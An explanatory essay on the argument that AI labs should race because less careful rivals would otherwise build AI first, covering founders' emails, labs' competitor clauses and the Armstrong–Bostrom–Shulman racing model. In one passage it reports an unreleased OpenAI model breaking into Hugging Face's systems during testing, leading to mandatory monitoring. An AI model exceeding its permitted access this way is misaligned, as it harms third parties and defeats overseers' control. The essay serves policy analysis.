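# Assumptions about rival AI labs' intentions and the "Racing to the Precipice" model

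## The argument that someone less careful will build it first

Leading AI companies mostly agree that the technology is dangerous, and several give the danger as a reason for building it, arguing that if they held back, someone less careful would build it first. This argument helped bring about two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, and versions of it now appear in their written safety rules. It is largely an argument about what rival developers can do and what they want.

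Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, made an early version of this argument in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, some months before they and others launched OpenAI. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages released through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's public replies to him.

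Here, a race is a competition in which developers benefit from finishing first and can work faster by taking fewer safety precautions. A team's capability is how good it is at building AI, apart from any speed it gains by skipping precautions. Its intentions are what it wants and how much risk it would accept.

### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs all of the following:

- Someone will build advanced AI whether or not this lab does.
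- The developer who would otherwise get there first is less careful.
- Joining the race improves the outcome by more than it speeds everyone else up.
- A lab that starts out careful stays careful once it has competitors.

Altman offered no evidence that AI was unstoppable. To believe it, a lab has to think that at least one rival has the talent, money and computing power to finish, and would carry on if others stopped. When labs keep matching each other's results within months, that is decent evidence of capability. Willingness to carry on is harder to establish, because it may depend on what the other labs do. A race can be a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no lab gains by changing its own choice alone. Each lab is then right that AI "will happen anyway" if it alone withdraws, even though all the labs together could still stop or slow it. Where they could, a lab has reason to seek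 an agreement before resorting to building.

The claim that a rival is less careful is about its intentions, and its capability is no evidence either way. Better evidence is how the rival behaved when a precaution went against its interests, such as whether it delayed a release or published an embarrassing test result. Altman's email gives no such evidence about Google. His follow-up of 24 June 2015 suggests that he was partly worried about one company holding so much power. He wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement", but he also wanted a foundation to own the technology and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed future "that seems the safest". The worry about power is a good reason to want a different builder, but it is separate from the worry about carelessness, and a new lab could address it while taking no more precautions than Google would have.

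A lab without good evidence about a rival may fall back on mirror imaging, which means assuming that the rival shares its own thinking and goals. Managers who would drop a safety test to avoid losing may assume that the rival's managers would too.

Even a correct ranking of labs by carefulness can go out of date quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" danger threshold in its own safety framework. Anthropic, meanwhile, said that its most capable models needed no pause so long as it followed the safeguards in its latest report. Axios, in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), called this "a bit of a script flip" because Anthropic had traditionally been the more publicly cautious of the two. Then, on 30 November, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models,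 as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These two announcements do not settle which company is more careful, but they do show that a reputation formed years earlier is poor evidence. If no likely winner is less careful than the newcomer, the newcomer increases competition without improving safety.

Invented numbers can illustrate the premise about joining. Suppose the existing lab would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster if it finished first, a careful newcomer would have a 10% chance, and the newcomer has a one in four chance of finishing first. If nothing else changes, the newcomer's entry lowers the overall risk from 30% to 25%. But if the extra competition makes both labs hurry, and hurrying raises each one's risk by more than five percentage points, entry makes things worse, even though the rival was less careful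 and would have built AI anyway. A lab therefore needs to know how rivals will react to its entry. The relevant evidence is whether rivals adopted the newcomer's safety practices and whether they brought forward their own releases or spending because of it. These effects are hard to compare because nobody can observe how the race would have gone without the newcomer.

The remaining evidence to consider is the lab's own conduct under pressure. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% extra computing. A lab that accepts this expense while its rivals do not will fall behind them, other things equal. If the labs are in a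 prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced, then a founder's good intentions are weak protection. A history of keeping expensive precautions while a rival pulled ahead would count as evidence.

OpenAI's history gives only modest grounds for confidence. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* concluded from testimony and internal documents that OpenAI's leaders were soon absorbed in power struggles and that the industry's leaders had drifted far from their early rhetoric. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the trial left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. A lab's motives can also change without its precautions getting weaker. But if its precautions do slip, the lab becomes the less careful developer it set out to forestall, and it has also added a competitor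 to the field.

### DeepMind as the rival

OpenAI's founders soon had a more specific opponent in mind than Google. This was DeepMind, the London lab that Google had bought in 2014. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI massive counteroffers "to try to kill it". He proposed raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Greg Brockman, another founder, later confirmed that OpenAI had raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch. Although the report about DeepMind was hearsay, the pay rise is a small early example of a lab spending more because of what it believed a rival was about to do.

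The less careful developer can also be hypothetical. In January 2016, someone wrote to Musk to warn that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that if AI makes a sudden leap in ability, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then sharing everything makes it easy for "someone unscrupulous" with enormous amounts of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. This plan for secrecy may well have been sensible, but because Sutskever named no rival, no fact about an actual competitor could have confirmed or refuted his reason for it.

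Musk's emails the following month were about an actual competitor, DeepMind. On 19 February 2016 he wrote that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" was rising every year and would probably pass 10% within two to three years, which did not sound crazy to him "given their resources". He added that "it is far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", so OpenAI should recruit harder, work with "a high sense of urgency" and achieve something significant within six to nine months. OpenAI (2024) published the same email in its own account of the quarrel. Sutskever replied the next morning that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and he listed several unsolved problems.

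Musk's rule is defensible for a company deciding how hard to recruit. Overestimating DeepMind would cost OpenAI some money, while underestimating it might lose OpenAI the race. But if a lab responds to a strong rival by taking fewer precautions, as in "Racing to the Precipice", the 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then overestimating the rival adds to the danger, and most of the harm falls on people outside both labs. Musk did not suggest cutting precautions, but his rule doesn't account for how urgency might affect them.

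The rule also concerns only capability. Three days later, Musk brought up intentions in an email to Brockman about salaries. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had cited DeepMind's resources and talent as grounds for thinking it capable, but in that email he gave no grounds for attributing this philosophy to it. Brockman replied "Read you loud and clear" and did not ask for any.

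The same reasoning could be applied to a different rival. In July 2017 Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, commented "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and added that this was maybe another reason to change course. Brockman agreed entirely, and wrote that OpenAI had to go from a non-profit to a for-profit company in 2018 and at some point become a government project. By OpenAI's account, its need for billions of dollars in computing was already a reason to become a for-profit, so China was at most an extra consideration. Still, a belief about a rival's intentions was among the reasons for giving up the non-profit form, which the founders had presented in 2015 as a way to be free of financial obligations.

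### Anthropic and the "race to the top"

Dario Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei describes their reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build it, so a company that chose well could lower the overall risk by existing. He calls the way this is supposed to work a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them. Responsible practices attract talented people, which pressures competitors to match those practices, and published risk analyses help society oversee the industry.

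Amodei denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", which is how many people understand the argument and is close to what Altman wrote in 2015. In Amodei's version, Anthropic tries to influence a careless rival and does not need to beat it. He can therefore assume less about rivals' intentions, because they do not have to care about safety for its own sake as long as they care about hiring, customers and the press. His main evidence is that when a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that a few such messages almost always make the other companies much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible and testable, but for now the support is the recollection of an interested party, who names neither the practices nor the companies in that passage.

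He acknowledges that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and he thinks its track record supports the strategy. That judgement depends on an estimate of how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, and reasonable people will differ widely on that estimate.

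The older form of the argument survives for authoritarian governments. Amodei holds that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had written that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. Authoritarian states do not lose job candidates to Anthropic, so the hiring mechanism does not affect them, which leaves staying ahead. To support that strategy, the evidence would have to show that an authoritarian state could plausibly finish first, that it would keep going if democracies slowed down, and that the result would be worse than a hurried win by a democracy. Export figures and chip counts are evidence about only the first of these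 claims.

### Competitor clauses in safety policies

Labs have also written beliefs about rivals into their own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release or keep developing. The published wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, but it was still using the framework to classify a new model in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* effective from 8 July 2026 has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors". Both documents have a clause that applies only if the company first establishes something about its rivals.

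| Clause | What the lab must first establish | What then follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: marginal risk | Rigorous confirmation that another developer has developed or released a system of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards in that area, but only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, if it acknowledges the change publicly, and if it stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim |
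| Anthropic: in the lead | Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Anthropic delays development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic: competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic matches or exceeds those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delays as needed until it can |
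| Anthropic: general upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

OpenAI needs evidence about a rival before it lowers its full safeguards, whereas Anthropic needs evidence about rivals before any of its three commitments binds. If they know nothing about their rivals, OpenAI therefore keeps its safeguards in place, while Anthropic has promised no delay. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and says it will then use its best judgment. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but does not commit to doing so.

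*Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a summary published by OpenAI, says the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025), but the next sentence of the summary sets fairly demanding conditions. The clause applies only to what a rival has done, not to guesses about what it might do. But if every careful lab adopted it, the least careful developer's safeguards would set the minimum for all of them, with each lab staying a little above it. Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less conspicuous way. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a new model's safeguards suffice, it considers, among other factors, "the baseline risk from other deployments", using whatever public evidence exists about other developers' safeguards. OpenAI does not require rigorous confirmation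 for this assessment.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that unilateral promise, citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Here the argument that someone less careful will build it first becomes a reason not to bind oneself. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so the change rests on a forecast of how rivals will behave.

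If Anthropic finds that the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' systems pose risk anyway, it must still describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected the decision. If the argument about other developers plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Neither requirement forces a delay when a capable and less careful competitor is close behind, which is the situation that worried Altman in 2015.

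The commitment for a lab in the lead may soon matter. A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, roughly the point at which AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". If the expected models are imminent, one of the two conditions for a mandatory delay is met. The other is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model.

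## How the 2016 model links rivalry to safety

Simple game theory gives one reason a lab might promise, as Anthropic does, to delay a dangerous AI model if it has a clear lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, found that if every developer knows how capable the others are, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. The journal *AI & Society* published the work under the same title in 2016 (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), with a new abstract that made the practical lessons conditional on the results holding in more realistic models.

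### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, and the losing teams' AIs have no effect.

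A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the team's enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's success as 40% as bad as a disaster.

The number µ sets how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. Going from full precautions to none always adds 1 to a team's score. That is more than enough for the weakest possible team to overtake the strongest if µ is 0.5, but it closes only a fifth of the gap between them if µ is 5. When µ is close to 0, skill hardly matters, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Nobody knows how to measure µ for real AI development, so the model's percentages illustrate its logic and are not forecasts.

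### How much safety each team keeps

Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know.

Suppose that nobody knows any capability, including its own. All teams then face the same decision and choose the same s. If one team shaves a tiny amount ε off its safety level, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth se to it, because it gets s from its own AI where it would have got s(1 − e) from a rival's. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n on average. Cutting stops paying when se/µ equals 1/n, so

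**s = µ/(en)**, or 1 if that is smaller.

Next, suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. More capable teams can afford more precautions, so try a rule of the form s = kx. Two teams whose capabilities differ by 1 then have scores that differ by only 1 − k, and shaving off ε takes a team past all rivals with up to ε/(1 − k) more capability. Since a team beats all n − 1 rivals with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹, this raises its chance of winning by a proportion of (n − 1)ε/((1 − k)x). Each extra win is worth kxe, and the cost is again ε whenever the team would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when (n − 1)ke = 1 − k, which gives

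**s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)**, or 1 if that is smaller.

With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety level is half its capability.

If everyone knows every capability, only the top two teams matter. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must choose a safety level just below s − lead, and that is also roughly its payoff from winning. Its payoff from losing is s(1 − e). It therefore undercuts the leader if s − lead is greater than s(1 − e), which is the same as s being greater than lead/e. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without provoking this:

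**s = lead/e**, or 1 if that is smaller.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the runner-up would undercut a leader that chose a safety level of 0.8. It could win with a safety level just under 0.5, for an expected payoff of just under 0.5, compared with 0.4 if it lost. If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up would get 0.3 either way and have no reason to undercut. If enmity were 1, the leader could choose a safety level no higher than 0.3 without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut. A leader whose lead is at least as large as its rivals' enmity can take full precautions.

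In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would if every team took full precautions. This is a problem for the argument that someone less careful will build AI first, because in this model a careless team never overtakes a careful leader. The danger comes from the precautions the leader gives up to stay in front, which leaves every team worse off. With two teams, µ = 1, an enmity of 1 and no information, each team has a one in two chance of winning and the winner's AI has a one in two chance of being safe, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, it would be 0.5, but either team could then gain by cutting its precautions slightly.

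### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster | When precautions can reach their maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en) | 0, if µ ≥ en |
| Own capability (private information) | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ), if µ ≥ en − e + 1 |
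| Every capability (public information) | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ), if µ ≥ e |

Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following risks.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
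| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 21.9% |

The top row can be checked by hand. Without information, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5. With private information, the winner's safety level is half its capability. The higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 1 averages two thirds, so the winner's safety level averages one third. With public information, the average safety level equals the average lead between the two teams, which is also one third.

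In this model, ignorance of teams' capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge of them. A team that learns its own capability does not become more careful. Even the strongest possible team, with x = µ, chooses a safety level of µ/(en − e + 1), which is no higher than the µ/(en) it would have chosen in ignorance, and every weaker team chooses less. A team that knows it is weak expects to win rarely, so it rarely suffers the consequences of cutting its precautions, while a small cut considerably improves its slim chances. Public information reduces safety when the top two teams learn that their capabilities are close. The average lead is µ/(n + 1), so the leader's average safety level is at most µ/(e(n + 1)), again below the level in ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a term for true information that can cause harm by being known.

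The abstract of "Racing to the Precipice" says that the danger increases the more the teams know, but this does not always hold in the model. With two teams (n = 2), an enmity of e = 0.5 and µ = 1, public information is safer, as the body of the paper acknowledges. The risk of disaster is 42% with public information and 56% with private information. When enmity is low and capabilities are public, even a small lead is enough for the leading team to take full precautions. With private information, a team takes full precautions only if its capability is at least en − e + 1, which is never below 1 however friendly the teams are.

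With two teams and µ = 1, as enmity shrinks towards zero, the risk also shrinks towards zero under public information, but levels off at about 33% under private information. In the private case, the teams' scores bunch so tightly that a team can overtake many possible rivals with a tiny cut in safety, so even a team that barely minds losing will make one. The reason to cut safety disappears only when enmity is exactly zero. Armstrong and colleagues are therefore right that reducing enmity helps, but goodwill alone may not be enough if the teams keep their capabilities secret.

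Private information is safer than public information when µ is high. With private information, a reckless winner must be a weak team whose rivals are all weak too, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. With public information, the winner is reckless whenever the top two teams are close, which becomes less likely only in proportion to 1/µ.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to the no-information case, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs that match one another's results within months are no longer close to that case. Their practical choice is between private and public information, and neither is always safer in the model.

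### Extra teams

Adding a team usually makes the race more dangerous. When teams have no information, another competitor lowers each team's chance of winning, so each has less to lose by cutting precautions. When information is public, another competitor tends to narrow the gap between the leader and the runner-up. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column of the table.

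Private information with a high µ is the exception. At µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. A team of a given capability takes fewer precautions against four rivals than against one, but only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is much less likely to be weak than the best of two.

In most versions of the model, founding a new lab adds to the danger simply by adding a competitor, even if the lab is exactly as careful as the others. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour encouraging teams to merge. They also recommend building trust, sharing technology and steering research towards approaches where skipping precautions gains little. They admit that some of this advice conflicts, because secrecy can make a race safer but also makes trust harder to build.

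### Rivals who think alike

The model has no variable for what a team believes about a rival's attitude to safety. All teams have the same enmity, they all know this, and they all do the same calculation, so each can predict the others by asking what it would do in their place. A real lab that reasoned this way would be mirror imaging, but the method works in the model because Armstrong and colleagues made the teams alike. They mention two possible refinements, different levels of enmity between different teams and uncertain information about capability, but leave both out.

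The model assumes that rivals are similar to oneself, so it cannot support the claim that they are, or the claim that they are worse. Its teams differ in safety levels only because of their positions in the race. It shows that developers with identical values, all of whom want to avoid disaster, can still run a large risk of one. A lab that sees a competitor cutting precautions therefore cannot infer from this alone that the competitor cares less about safety, since the competitor may just be behind or only narrowly ahead.

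In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, examine a bad case in which companies care only about profit. They do not find this plausible, and they warn that treating companies that way can be self-fulfilling.

### What enmity measures

A team's enmity, e, depends on how much it fears disaster as well as on its hostility to rivals. The scale fixes the team's own success at 1 and disaster at 0, so e is the loss from being beaten divided by the loss from a disaster, both measured from the team's own success. If a team values winning at 100, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −900, its enmity is only 100/1,000, or 0.1, even though it gets nothing from the rival's success. If its rivals have the same values and everyone knows every team's capability, a lead of 0.1 is enough for the leading team to take full precautions.

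A lab that believes AI could kill everyone should therefore have low enmity in this sense, even towards a competitor it dislikes. The exception is a lab that thinks the competitor's success would be close to a catastrophe, which is roughly how Musk wrote about DeepMind in 2016. The model uses a single number, e, for both dislike and dread, so it can't show which of them a change in e comes from. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by including a separate value for the harm from disaster, which can exceed the value of winning.

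Armstrong and colleagues also exclude enmity above 1, which would describe a team that prefers disaster to a rival's victory. This exclusion matters less with public information, because the runner-up already drops all its precautions at an enmity of 1, so greater enmity cannot make it faster. In the other two cases, the same calculations would give even lower safety levels.

### One round and one winner

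In the 2016 model, each team chooses its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest picturing this as a gradual process in which every team cuts safety a little, sees the others do the same, and cuts a little more. But over a long competition, a lab could also hold back for as long as its rivals did. The model can't represent this, or a lab that becomes more careful as its systems become more dangerous, as OpenAI did when it slowed the release of Astra. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and find that they can sustain restraint when the risk of disaster is high enough. Because its teams choose only once, the 2016 model is probably too pessimistic about labs that can observe one another.

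The model's assumption of a finish line is also questionable. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which coming second is not a final defeat. Latecomers can build on the leader's research and learn from how the market received its products, and these advantages sometimes outweigh those of being first. If first place is worth less, enmity in the model's sense is lower and teams keep more of their precautions. A perpetual race can still be dangerous if being ahead brings at least a moderate advantage and several companies are close together.

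In the model, the team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race between two evenly matched teams. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the race and find that public information about teams' capabilities is less risky than private information, unless small leads are nearly decisive.

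The model is too optimistic because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In the model, a leader with a large enough lead takes full precautions and the risk is zero, whatever the teams behind it are doing. In reality, several labs now run powerful systems at the same time, and a lab in third place can have a serious accident.

### Precautions that pay for themselves

In the formula c − s, every precaution slows a team down. A common objection is that safety work often improves the product. Customers want systems that do what they ask, and a company that releases a harmful one may damage its reputation or lose a lawsuit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how this might work when one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal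 advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so agencies will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. The supplier therefore profits from safety even if nobody blames it for the accidents. Competition generally improves safety here by leading the agencies to invest more in it than would maximise their industry's profits. But the supplier may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its safety work.

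This is a good reason to doubt that competition erodes every kind of safety, but it does not apply to the disasters in the 2016 model. Tsoy covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks, and assumes that additional safety training never makes a model less useful. Customers reward a company for avoiding harms that they can notice and that fall on them. Askell and colleagues observe that buyers will struggle to judge the safety of a complex AI system, and that some harms fall on people who bought nothing, much as faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver. In a disaster that affects everyone, the developer's customers would bear only a small part of the damage.

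Some techniques might reduce even extreme risks while making AI more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues for looking for such techniques. It describes the best imaginable case as a technique that eliminates the risk of existential catastrophe and is so useful that anyone trying to build advanced AI has to adopt it. Labs would then not need to reach an agreement or trust one another, but this best case is a hope about future research.

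The best answer to the objection is to read s more narrowly. Whatever their rivals do, teams will adopt precautions that pay for themselves, which puts a floor under the safety level. In the example with two teams, an enmity of 1, µ = 1 and no information, suppose that such precautions are enough for a safety level of 0.6. Competition would otherwise push the level down to 0.5, so the floor cuts the risk from 50% to 40%. Neither team has any more reason than before to go above the floor. Competition can still erode precautions that take time or money without improving the product, such as a postponed release or the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring.

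## What uncertain or mistaken beliefs about rivals do

When precautions slow a lab down, its best choice can depend on what it expects its rivals to do, and those expectations may be wrong. The 2016 model leaves this problem out because all its teams have the same level of enmity and know that they do.

### When beliefs change the choice

Suppose two labs each choose between being careful and racing, and that one lab's payoffs are as follows.

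| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab is careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 3 | 2 |

If the rival is careful with probability p, being careful is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Being careful is therefore better when p is above 2/3. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will show restraint. It has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, one where both labs are careful and one where both race, and both labs prefer the first. But a lab that puts the chance of a careful rival at 60% will race, while a lab with the same preferences that puts it at 70% will be careful.

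If the 3 is changed to a 5, a lab gains by racing against a careful rival. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p whatever p is. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, so reassuring the lab about its rival's intentions makes no difference. Only changing the payoffs would help, such as by adding a penalty for racing.

Labs that distrust each other will race in an assurance game, just as labs do in a prisoner's dilemma, so racing doesn't show which game they are in.

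### Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, argued that people too readily assume the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. She starts with an ordinary arms race, in which building weapons costs one unit and a player with more weapons than its opponent takes ten units from it. Building is always the better choice. She then supposes that if either player builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose ten units in a catastrophe. If they survive, a lone builder still takes ten units from the other. The expected payoffs become:

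| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player refrains** | 0 | −10 |
| **Player builds** | −1 | −6 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. With these numbers, refraining is the better choice only if the rival is at least 80% likely to refrain, so even a 50% chance of catastrophe does not make restraint an easy choice. If the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Above 90%, building is never the better choice. Grace stresses that she made up the numbers and claims only that it is far from obvious which game real developers are playing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) again argued that going fast is not clearly good for a developer, even from a selfish point of view.

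Grace also reports her friends' reply that if there is some hope of surviving, and the other side will build AI anyway, it may be worth racing so that the side with better values controls the future. The other side might also ignore one's safety research. Much of this reply depends on beliefs about the rival's intentions, but Grace answers that racing may be a mistake even if those beliefs are right. In one of her spreadsheet models, the opponent does no safety work and is somewhat more likely to waste or ruin the future. Unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. A player that puts everything into safety has no chance of winning, but half of its safety work carries over to the opponent. Doing so is still the player's best choice, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than the lost chance of victory. The result depends on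 the opponent using the research, which her friends doubted.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates when the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. Let W be the gain from winning safely and D the loss from doom, both relative to nobody building. If the rival refrains, building alone is worse than not building once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D). If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times, 1%. By that standard, several heads of AI companies have given estimates of the danger high enough to put them in an assurance game.

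The post quotes an objection from the commentator Hunter Ash that nuclear deterrence works because a country that is attacked can retaliate, whereas a country whose rival secretly builds a well-behaved superintelligence has lost and can't respond. The post answers that the fear of losing never turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. This is true in its model, since the threshold between the two games doesn't depend on how bad losing is. But the fear of losing does raise the confidence that a side needs before it holds back. Suppose the chance of doom is 20% and doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that the other will. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be 62% sure. Closer to the threshold, at an 11% chance of doom, it needs to be 90% sure even if losing is only as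 bad as winning is good. An agreement can therefore be possible in theory and still fail because neither side can check on the other.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a greater danger does not restrain developers once a race is under way. A catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so the expected harm is the same whether a developer deploys or waits, and it cancels out of the decision. Grace's table shows the same effect when the rival builds. The player faces a 50% chance of catastrophe whether or not it joins in, so only the prize matters, and building is better. When the rival refrains, the harm does not cancel out, because the player would create the danger by building. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate, and contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose before the race begins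 and mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm is large enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a rival would respond to restraint. The harm also cancels out completely only if a second developer adds no risk, which is doubtful if competition makes both of them hurry.

### Misjudging a rival's enmity

The calculation that follows adds mistaken beliefs to the 2016 model and is not in the original paper.

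When everyone knows every team's capability, the leader's best safety level is its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity. If the leader does not know that enmity, it has to guess. In one example, the leader has an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, and the runner-up sees the leader's safety level before choosing its own.

| Enmity the leader expects | Runner-up's real enmity | Leader's safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster |
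|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.8 | Leader | 20% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | Runner-up | Just over 40% |

In the second row, the leader assumes that its rival is as hostile as itself and picks a safety level of 0.2, though it would also have won at 0.8. The mistake raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%. It also cuts the leader's expected payoff from 0.8 to 0.2 and the runner-up's from 0.6 to 0.15.

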